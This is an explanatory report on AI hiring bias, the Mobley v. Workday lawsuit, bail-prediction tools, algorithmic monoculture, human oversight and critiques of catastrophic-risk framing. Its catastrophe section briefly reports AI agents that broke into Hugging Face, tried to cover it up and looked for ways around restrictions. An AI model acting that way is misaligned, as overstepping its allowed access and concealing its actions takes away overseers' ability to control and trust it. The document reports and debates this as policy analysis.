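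The more serious limitation is that these experiments tested language models directly, not the products that employers buy. A vendor may use an older kind of scoring program, add its own instructions or remove names before scoring, and each employer then chooses its own cutoff. Vendors rarely let outsiders test the finished product, though regulators can sometimes get more access. Wilson and Caliskan note that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office audited AI recruitment software and made almost 300 recommendations about fairness and privacy. For now, the experiments show that a language model's preferences can appear, vanish or reverse after changes that an employer would consider trivial, so an employer can't rely on a test of the same model in a different setting.

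### Disparate impact

Disparate impact is a legal theory under which a hiring practice can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group more than others, even without proof that the employer meant to discriminate. The theory suits hiring software because software has no intentions. Under the main American employment law, applicants must first show that a particular practice causes the difference. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that would do less harm.

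A common rough test is the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 White applicants and 225 of 1,000 Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates, 22.5 to 30 per cent, is 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.8. A gap of 2.12 points between rates of 50 and 47.88 per cent gives a ratio of about 0.96 and would pass easily, although it would affect many people across millions of applications. Wilson and colleagues point out that the 0.8 threshold is a legal tradition and that no evidence shows it measures unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9.

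The federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact theory. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* mentions, as background to the Workday case, that President Trump issued an executive order in April 2025 against federal agencies' use of the theory. The EEOC had also withdrawn its guidance on AI and hiring after Trump took office. An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so applicants can still bring these claims themselves, but they now have to do so without the EEOC, which investigated iTutorGroup.

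### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, lost his IT job in about 2017. He then applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software, and every employer rejected him. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend, which made him suspect that no human had looked at his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

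Workday replied that it sells software and doesn't hire people for its customers. American law covers employers, employment agencies and the agents of employers, so Mobley had to show that Workday could be one of these. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that in July 2024 the court let him proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent. Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. She decided only whether his allegations, if true, could support a case. If the agent theory succeeds, applicants will be able to sue one software company over a tool that hundreds of employers use.

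On 16 May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into, over alleged age discrimination. Her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) held that Mobley had adequately alleged "a unified policy", the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for preliminary approval as a "low bar". At this stage the court mainly decides whether to notify other possible victims, and it examines the evidence more strictly later. Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement by Mobley's lawyers, says the suit was open to anyone who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and was 40 or over at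 the time. More than 15,000 people joined by the deadline of 7 March 2026.

The plaintiffs later amended their complaint, and on 22 June 2026 Lin largely denied Workday's request to dismiss parts of the new version. Workday had argued that California's employment law shouldn't apply to, for example, a Texan applying to a Texas employer. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a law firm's podcast for employers, explains that Lin disagreed because the complaint alleges that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that she also allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a warning sign, which could disadvantage people who have been ill or disabled. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

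In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal another ruling that job applicants can sue over disparate impact under the federal age discrimination law. Her reason was that an appeal at this stage wouldn't move the case forward, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Lin had not yet decided whether to allow a class action when some news reports said in the summer that one would go ahead. The plaintiffs asked her for class status only in September. They argued that separate lawsuits would be too complicated and expensive for individuals (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability, and Workday says they could include millions of people.

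### The plaintiffs' figures and Workday's reply

According to Duane Morris, the plaintiffs' experts found that rejection rates differed from the expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. The figure for Black women was higher than either. A standard deviation measures how far a result typically differs from the expected one by chance. If there were no real difference, a result more than two standard deviations away would be unusual, and one 18 away would be practically impossible.

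The number of standard deviations depends on how many people applied as well as on the size of the gap. Suppose employers reject half of all applicants. With 10,000 Black and 10,000 White applicants, 18 standard deviations would mean rejection rates about 13 percentage points apart. With a million in each group, a gap of only 1.3 points would produce the same figure. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the result, but we can't tell from this figure alone how much worse Black applicants did, or why.

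The plaintiffs also point to rejections that arrived within minutes, at night or at weekends. The timing suggests that software sent the messages, but it doesn't show that a biased score caused the rejections, because a simple rule about qualifications could reject applicants just as quickly. One of the plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, says that some employers told her she didn't meet a job's minimum requirements when she did. If so, the software may have made an ordinary mistake, which could be serious for her without being discrimination.

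Workday asked Lin on 10 November 2026 to refuse class status and break up the age collective. It argued that the plaintiffs have no common evidence that Workday made hiring decisions for its customers, according to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama. Workday says the three features came from two companies, used different training data and have different settings at each employer. It also says most of its customers have never used Candidate Skills Match. On this account, a judge would have to examine each job separately to find out who or what had rejected an applicant.

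Workday's reply on causation may be harder for the plaintiffs to answer. Workday says their expert declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused the differences. It adds that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. That weakens any argument that a string of rejections is, on its own, evidence of biased software. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so the similarity doesn't show that the features are harmless either. A better test would compare how often each group succeeded with a feature on and off, for similar jobs and similarly qualified people.

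Workday also says the expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. If that is right, the plaintiffs have no statistics for the age claim, the only one the judge has already let thousands of people join. In her order, she called the effect on applicants over 40 the critical issue in that claim.

Workday says that its software considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products for bias. These claims and the plaintiffs' figures both come from parties to the case, and no court has found that the software discriminates. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

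### Why applicants rarely find out

A rejected applicant usually receives a short email or nothing. She doesn't see her score, the cutoff or the other applications, so she can't tell whether the cause was a biased tool or strong competition. Experts told Reuters that there may have been so few lawsuits over hiring software because many applicants don't know that employers are using it.

Workday has asked the court to break up the age-discrimination collective, arguing that for the great majority of its 15,000 members there is no evidence that the company's AI features ever scored them. That may be true, since many employers never switched the features on. But applicants have no way of knowing which employers did.

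Wilson and Caliskan point out that American law requires employers who use an applicant's credit report to tell the applicant, and to say if it contributed to a rejection. The applicant can then dispute any mistakes. They suggest similar rules for AI hiring tools, which only a few states and cities regulate.

New York City tried to make such tools more visible with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers using an automated hiring tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates selection rates or average scores by sex and race, and compares each group with the one that did best. The law doesn't require the tool to pass the audit, and it doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability, so the audit wouldn't have revealed the age rule that iTutorGroup allegedly used.

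Employers can avoid even these duties if a person has enough say in the decision. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its tool is covered. Wilson and Caliskan warn that some of the worst practices may therefore go unreported. The Washington experiment suggests that this exemption is unwise, because people who reviewed biased recommendations mostly accepted them.

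The city has also done little to enforce the law. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency responsible. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them it was used.

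## Are automated decisions worse than the human decisions they replace?

Recruiters, judges and benefits officers also make mistakes, and some discriminate, so an applicant whom software wrongly rejects might have done no better with a human recruiter. Software has done better than people in some careful studies and worse in others. Its particular danger is that many institutions can use the same program, so the same mistake can count against a person everywhere she applies.

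### Bail decisions

Soon after an arrest, an American judge must decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a program trained on past cases could predict this better than judges do.

Court records make the comparison difficult because they show only what released defendants did. If the program would release someone whom a judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have committed a crime. The researchers got around part of this problem by using differences in how strict judges are, since chance largely determines which judge hears a case.

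Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Defendants are assigned to judges at random, so the two groups of 100 should be similar. The researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judge released, whose later behaviour is on record, and have the program pick the ten riskiest to jail. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the 80 whom the strict judge released, the program has chosen better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

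Strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest defendants. Judges also released almost half of the defendants whom the program put in the riskiest 1 per cent, and police rearrested 63 per cent of those released. In one simulation, the program could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people awaiting trial without increasing crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the program could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

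These are estimates of what a program could achieve. To jail fewer people, it would have to release some whom judges had jailed, so the second figure depends on assumptions about how those people would have behaved. The simulation also assumes that courts would follow the program's recommendations.

In a less encouraging randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge's decisions were no more accurate when the judge saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment. Like COMPAS, this tool scores defendants for risk. It uses their age and criminal history, and recommends either cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit with the court, or release on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which compared 948 cases in which the judge saw the recommendation with 943 in which the judge did not.

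Following the tool automatically would have made the judge's decisions worse. The judge imposed cash bail in 25 per cent of the cases decided without seeing the tool's recommendation, while the tool would have recommended it in 37 per cent of them. More people who would not have committed a crime would have had to post cash bail.

The trial tested a different tool in one county, so it doesn't refute the bail simulation. But a program that could beat judges in a simulation does little for defendants if courts buy a worse one or judges ignore it. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on AI in criminal courts in *Man and Machine* and concluded that AI has so far had modest effects, at most, on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

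### AI interviewers in the Philippines

Hiring offers better evidence of a practical benefit. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. After an initial screening, they randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent identified itself as an AI at the start, followed the same guide as the recruiters, and could adapt its follow-up questions.

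Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 per cent received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a recruiter, an increase of 12 per cent, although the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse than they did. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. Much of that increase comes from the extra offers. But among people who had accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6 per cent more likely to be working there a month later, which suggests that the firm hadn't simply lowered its standards. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), reports that the people hired were no less productive.

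Applicants didn't seem to mind being interviewed by an AI, and 78 per cent chose it over a recruiter when given the option. In a survey, 3.30 per cent of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 per cent of those interviewed by a recruiter. But 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7 per cent. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews.

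The AI only collected information. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and the applicant's test results, then decided whom to hire, so the experiment doesn't show that AI makes better hiring decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, warns against generalising from one provider and one kind of job in one country. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as PSG's chief AI economist. The firm had no role in the analysis, but another team should repeat the experiment elsewhere.

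### How much do human employers discriminate?

The best comparison for the audits of hiring software is an experiment that Kline, Rose and Walters reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2021). They sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively White names.

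This 2.1-point gap is almost the same as the 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo, and larger than the gaps they found in several newer models. The comparison is rough, because the language models answered a researcher's question and the employers had real jobs to fill. Some employers may also have used screening software, so their gap may not come from human decisions alone. Still, it's hard to argue that a biased program must be worse than the recruiters it replaces.

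Discrimination varied widely among employers. Kline and colleagues found that the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. On average, employers did not significantly favor men or women, but J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* notes that some companies were more likely to hire women and others men. An applicant who meets a biased employer therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a fairer one.

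If all 108 companies used a single model with a 2.1-point bias, average discrimination would stay the same, but Black applicants would no longer have fairer companies to apply to.

### Ten employers and one model

Monoculture means that many institutions rely on the same or similar decision systems, so their errors affect the same people. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop of nearly identical plants.

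Suppose a million suitable applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, about 6 applicants will be rejected by all ten. If all ten use one model that gives each applicant the same result everywhere, about 300,000 will be.

| Out of a million suitable applicants | Independent errors | One shared model |
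|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful rejections per applicant | 3 | 3 |
| Applicants with no wrongful rejections | about 28,000 | 700,000 |
| Applicants with one to nine | about 972,000 | 0 |
| Applicants with ten | about 6 | 300,000 |

The employers make three million wrongful rejections in both cases. When their errors are independent, almost everyone is wrongly rejected a few times but still gets an offer somewhere, whereas 300,000 people get no offers when the employers share a model.

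Adding a second model can help about as much as making the shared model much more accurate. If the shared model's error rate fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the number of people wrongly rejected by all ten employers would fall by two-thirds, to 100,000. If instead five employers used one model and five used another with unrelated errors, both at the original rate of 0.3, the number would be 90,000.

Human errors aren't fully independent either. Ten recruiters may all distrust a gap in a CV or prefer the same universities, so they would all reject far more than six of the same people. The number of people rejected by every recruiter depends heavily on how much their mistakes overlap, which an average error rate doesn't measure.

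### Who loses from monoculture?

Employers can also lose from sharing an algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes how each employer may have a good reason to adopt a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement, even though employers as a group could hire better people without it. If the algorithm underrates an excellent candidate, every employer that uses it will pass her over. Employers that judged candidates separately would each make more mistakes, but one of them might notice her.

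Economists disagree about how large this loss is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on it for one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare can be high even when the same people keep losing out.

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman are more concerned with those people. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), they argue that a single arbitrary decision usually isn't a serious moral wrong. An applicant rejected by one employer for a silly reason can apply elsewhere. The rejection becomes a serious wrong when the same algorithm, or different ones based on the same data, shuts her out of a whole sector. This can happen even if the system treats racial groups equally on average, because the people it misjudges may share no legally protected trait.

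Their argument implies that the number of employers using a system matters morally. A quirk in one shop's hiring rule is a nuisance to an applicant, but the same quirk in software used by many employers, such as Workday's, could damage that person's career through repeated rejections.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying from different companies may not be enough for employers to avoid monoculture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so they would have matched a third of the time by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different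 companies had made them.

The researchers then had 20 models rate real CVs for real job descriptions and simulated a market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently and at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, and this part of the simulation didn't separate them from good applicants whom the models misjudged.

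Monoculture also had an advantage in the simulation. Applicants who found work were more likely to get a job they wanted when every employer used the same model, because they had several offers to choose from. The number of jobs was fixed, so employers they turned down hired other people. Monoculture also made persistence less important. When employers chose at random, applying for 30 jobs instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to be hired, compared with only about twice as likely when employers shared a model. This is fairer to people who lack the time to send many applications, but worse for those who hope the next employer will judge them differently.

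Kim and colleagues' results depend on who gets shut out, and a newer experiment suggests that older people may be shut out more often. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models from different companies choose between pairs of invented candidates. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that person less than half the time. The models excluded 5.6 per cent of candidates before post-training and 17.3 per cent after it.

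Most of this increase had a legitimate cause, since post-training made the models give more weight to skills and experience and therefore agree more often. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older candidates. The post-trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of the older group and 14.5 per cent of the younger one. These percentages may not apply to actual hiring, because Bone and colleagues used short profiles instead of full CVs and real employers' procedures vary. An audit that tests one tool at a time, as New York City's law requires, would not detect this kind of overlap.

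### Does a human reviewer correct the mistakes?

Many laws and company policies rely on a person to catch the software's errors. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that they assume people can do this, although the evidence suggests they usually can't. Requiring human review can then make matters worse, because it gives an agency an excuse to adopt a faulty system and lets it blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

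Reviewers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule, Green told the Financial Times, in comments that Hindi (2025) repeats in *Green*. They may also see only the information that the software used, which gives them little reason to disagree.

The University of Washington hiring experiment shows that human reviewers can adopt a system's bias instead of correcting it. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, reports that people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it recommended up to 90 per cent of the time, while people without AI advice chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates.

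People can also apply accurate advice unevenly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, and some also saw a risk score. Seeing a score reduced the probability of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent, but raised it for poorer ones from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. In another study, pathologists did better with a program's help when it was right about a type of liver cancer and worse when it was wrong.

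When the Dane County judge could see the tool's advice, the judge refused to impose cash bail in 162 of the 335 cases where the tool recommended it. The tool alone would have produced more false positives, so the judge's independence protected some defendants. Human review may work better in bail decisions than in hiring, because the defendant has a hearing and the judge would have to make a decision even without the software, whereas a recruiter with 600 applications uses software to avoid reading them.

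Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for a decision before using it, and to provide evidence that any planned human review works. The public could then approve or reject the plan. This would take longer than adding a reviewer, but it would at least require someone to test the reviewer as well as the software.

### When automation does more harm

Software that makes mistakes less often than people do can still harm more people if it makes many more decisions. Suppose a benefits office's staff check 20,000 claims a year and wrongly stop payment on 10 per cent of them, affecting 2,000 people. Software that checks a million claims and wrongly stops payment on 2 per cent would affect 20,000. The speed that made Robodebt so harmful is more welcome when a decision gives people something, such as automatic approval of a benefit, because mistakes in their favour don't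 leave them without money for food or rent.

Appeals can make up much of the difference. If the office in this example kept paying people until they had answered, and that corrected nine out of ten mistakes, about 2,000 people would wrongly lose their benefits, the same number as before automation. An appeal that begins after payments stop helps much less, even if the claimant eventually wins. In hiring, the usual remedy for a wrongful rejection is to apply elsewhere, which monoculture prevents from working.

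One large advantage of software over people is that investigators can trace and repeat its decisions. Kline and colleagues had to send tens of thousands of applications to detect discrimination by employers, and they couldn't see why any recruiter had ignored a particular one. An auditor with access to a program can run a paired-CV test in seconds. If the program is at fault, its developer can correct it for every customer at once, whereas an employer might have to retrain hundreds of recruiters. But this advantage exists only if the institution keeps records and lets somebody examine them.

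The AI interviewer in the Philippines met several of these conditions. Applicants knew they were talking to an AI, a recruiter decided each case, and the researchers had transcripts of the interviews. By contrast, a model that hundreds of employers use to reject people automatically and without explanation could be more accurate than any one of their recruiters and still leave a larger number of suitable people without work.

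## Why do critics reject the catastrophic-risk framing?

Critics of the catastrophic-risk framing usually accept that AI can be dangerous, but they argue that the evidence for present harm is far better than the evidence for future catastrophe, that talk of rogue machines obscures who is responsible, that alarm helps companies sell AI, and that the public is listening to the wrong experts. Most also accept the argument that worry about catastrophe distracts from other work, but their other objections don't depend on it.

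### Documented harm and conjecture

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue from evidence, listing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. These harms have already happened to real people, whereas Bender and Hanna call the threat of extinction imaginary. They also accuse company laboratories of supporting claims about that threat with "junk science" that outsiders can't reproduce because the companies keep their training data secret.

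The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini takes a similar view in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023). Her best-known research, with Timnit Gebru, found that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Other researchers can check that finding by repeating the test, which they can't do for claims about human extinction.

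Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, adds a moral point in an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. AI systems already threaten low-paid workers, disabled people and others with little power. She argues that waiting for a danger that also threatens the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter until they reach that person.

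El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues from the historical record. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could start a runaway process in which each machine designs a better one. Sixty years later nobody had observed this, or an AI with strategic awareness of its own, and El Louadi thinks so long an absence should make us more sceptical. The absence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for most of that time no computer could have done anything of the kind. It also became less complete eight months after he wrote, when OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face and tried to cover it up, although they showed no sign of runaway self-improvement.

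People who worry about catastrophe reply that engineers made aircraft safer partly by studying crashes, but nobody could study human extinction afterwards. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of past cases as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely. The argument is also weaker for smaller catastrophes, which would leave survivors and might follow partial failures that people could investigate.

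### Would there be a warning?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argue that we would see an extinction coming, which is a better answer than pointing to the lack of past cases. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is possible, then ask how it could kill us. Species have usually driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting them or changing the environment, and the researchers think none of these applies to AI at present.

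AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep us alive. To manage without us, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Robots are improving more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each stage of building such an economy. Richards and colleagues call these stages checkpoints. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint, and they think it would be dangerous even if the AI wasn't very intelligent.

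This is a strong objection to predictions that AI will kill everyone within a few years, but it is less reassuring in general, because a checkpoint helps only if people notice it and are willing to stop. Brauner and Chan expect competition to push companies to replace expensive workers with AI, until software controls much of a society's production, management and military power. Each step would probably look like an ordinary investment.

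There might also be less warning than Richards and colleagues expect. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, worries that future groups of agents could hide their tracks better and that companies could play down what happened. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes her as saying that the incident felt more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover". That is a judgement, and nobody has a way to measure it. But a catastrophe short of extinction, such as a long failure of banks or power grids, wouldn't require an automated economy first.

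### What is a small chance of extinction worth?

Many people who take catastrophic risk seriously don't claim that extinction is likely. They multiply its probability by the number of people who would die. With a world population of 8 billion, a 1 per cent chance of extinction gives 80 million expected deaths, although the actual number would be either 8 billion or zero.

A project to prevent extinction would probably reduce the risk without removing it. The last column below shows how many expected deaths it would avert if it reduced the risk by a hundredth, for example from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

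| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths averted by cutting the risk by a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 8 million |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 80 |

The arithmetic is the same in each row, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the probability. At 1 in 100, the project would be among the best things a government could pay for, but at 1 in a million, a modest road-safety scheme might save more people.

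The probability of an AI catastrophe cannot be estimated from frequency data. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts it with the chance of heads, which anyone can estimate by tossing a coin many times. Surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements about something that has never happened. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such figures guesswork and says the percentage sign makes them look mathematical.

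The lack of data is as much a problem for people who are confident that the risk is tiny. Richards and colleagues call extinction by rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and compare it with an asteroid strike, which governments spend relatively little to prevent. But astronomers can estimate the chance of a strike from old craters and the asteroids they track, and nobody has similar evidence for AI. Even if it refuses to estimate the risk, a government that spends nothing on prevention acts as if the risk were negligible.

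Richards and colleagues also compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so the wager works however unlikely hell is. They say anyone who accepted the AI version would have to consider bombing data centres, which almost no AI researcher wants to do.

The comparison doesn't fit the table, where every number is finite and a low enough probability makes the problem small. It fits longtermist versions of the argument better, because they count everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, even a one-in-a-million chance of it would mean a million expected lives lost, and larger guesses about the future population would raise that total without limit. Rejecting longtermism doesn't remove the worry, though, because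 somebody who thinks the risk is 10 per cent within a decade can make the case without counting future generations.

### Trading people against a sum

Loi and colleagues raise another objection that would hold even if we knew the probability. They belong to a tradition in ethics that says people have rights, and that benefits to others can't simply outweigh those rights. Extinction is easy to put into a formula because deaths can be counted, but nobody can count dignity or justice in the same way. They think a formula that looks neutral therefore favours people who judge actions only by adding up results.

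Suppose a government could reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million by jailing 1,000 people it knows are innocent. This would save 8,000 lives in expectation, more than the 1,000 it would ruin. Most of us would still think it terribly wrong, because the government would be using those people for someone else's benefit. Similarly, the Australian government couldn't have justified false Robodebt claims by spending the proceeds on AI safety.

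But the objection doesn't rule out spending money to prevent a catastrophe. Paying for safety research doesn't violate a benefit claimant's rights, unless it takes money that the government owes her. The people who would die in a catastrophe also have rights, although nobody can yet say who they are. The objection is strongest against anyone who treats present injustice as unimportant because it harms few people.

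### Who is responsible when a machine goes rogue?

In a September 2026 interview with WIRED, quoted in a post by Moskovitz (2026), Timnit Gebru asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls down, she said, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient. She thinks AI companies avoid the first question when they say their models "went rogue".

The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* describes superintelligent AI as the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass responsibility along until it disappears. The article argues that the more we discuss what a machine might decide to do, the less we discuss what its makers are doing now. Earlier disasters such as Robodebt show why critics care about this. Officials chose Robodebt's unlawful rule and misled people about it, and a story about an out-of-control algorithm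 would have helped them avoid blame.

Bender sees the same problem in how companies design chatbots. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she points out that a chatbot says "I", although she sees no self behind the word, and displays moving dots as if somebody were typing. Companies choose these features, which encourage users to imagine a mind. She wants governments to regulate what companies do, through laws on privacy, fraud and the environmental effects of data centres, rather than the actions of a thinking machine.

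Describing a machine's behaviour in terms of goals doesn't have to excuse its makers. A dog's owner is more responsible for its fourth bite than for its first, because by then he knew it was likely to bite. A company that knows its agents look for ways around restrictions has a similar duty to contain them. Bridge inspectors study how the steel failed as well as who signed the plans. With an AI agent, studying how it failed includes asking what it was trying to achieve.

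Many people who worry about catastrophe also want companies held responsible. Brauner and Chan call for independent audits of AI laboratories and for public oversight of the computing power they use. Liability law mostly works by making somebody pay after the damage. That can deter a careless employer or landlord, but it would do much less to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for, so governments would also need rules that apply before a system is built or released.

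### Does alarm help the industry?

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) describes it as criticism that wildly exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it. A warning that a product could end the world implies that it can do almost anything, which may impress investors and customers.

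Bender argues that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia both say that all-powerful AI is inevitable and close, so the sensible thing is to buy it as soon as possible. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, goes further and asks whether talk of apocalypse is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

Critics also think alarm helps companies avoid regulation. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses the heads of leading AI companies of trying to avoid liability under existing laws by presenting faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Loi and colleagues note that a distant catastrophe is a convenient worry for a company,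 because its profits are safe unless the catastrophe happens, and by then they no longer matter.

Exaggerated claims about AI can harm workers even when the technology doesn't work. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* argues that employers use the threat of replacing people with AI to make them accept lower pay and harder work. Some companies that claimed to have replaced staff with AI later quietly rehired them or brought in gig workers.

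The claim that warnings about AI are a conspiracy to sell it fits poorly with who is giving them. Brauner and Chan say that most people who signed the 2023 extinction statement, themselves included, were academics who didn't work for industry. Bender and Hanna could reply that many academic groups depend on industry money, which they complain about in their article, but that would not explain why public officials are concerned. Phillips cites the British government's AI Security Institute and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned that AI could threaten the banking system.

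The companies' actions in 2026 also make the marketing theory harder to believe. Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press reported another pause in September. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after safety tests. A company can't sell a model it hasn't released. Big Technology concludes that the warnings, if they are marketing, are "a massive failure", because calls for pauses threaten the growth that AI companies need to justify their valuations before selling shares to the public.

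This evidence isn't decisive. OpenAI paused after embarrassing incidents, when looking careful had some commercial value, and The Contrarian suggests that a general slowdown could give certain companies more time to make money before a share sale. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker asks who would set the pace, and suspects that a few large companies want everyone else to accept their timetable. She also recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, though the model now seems quaint.

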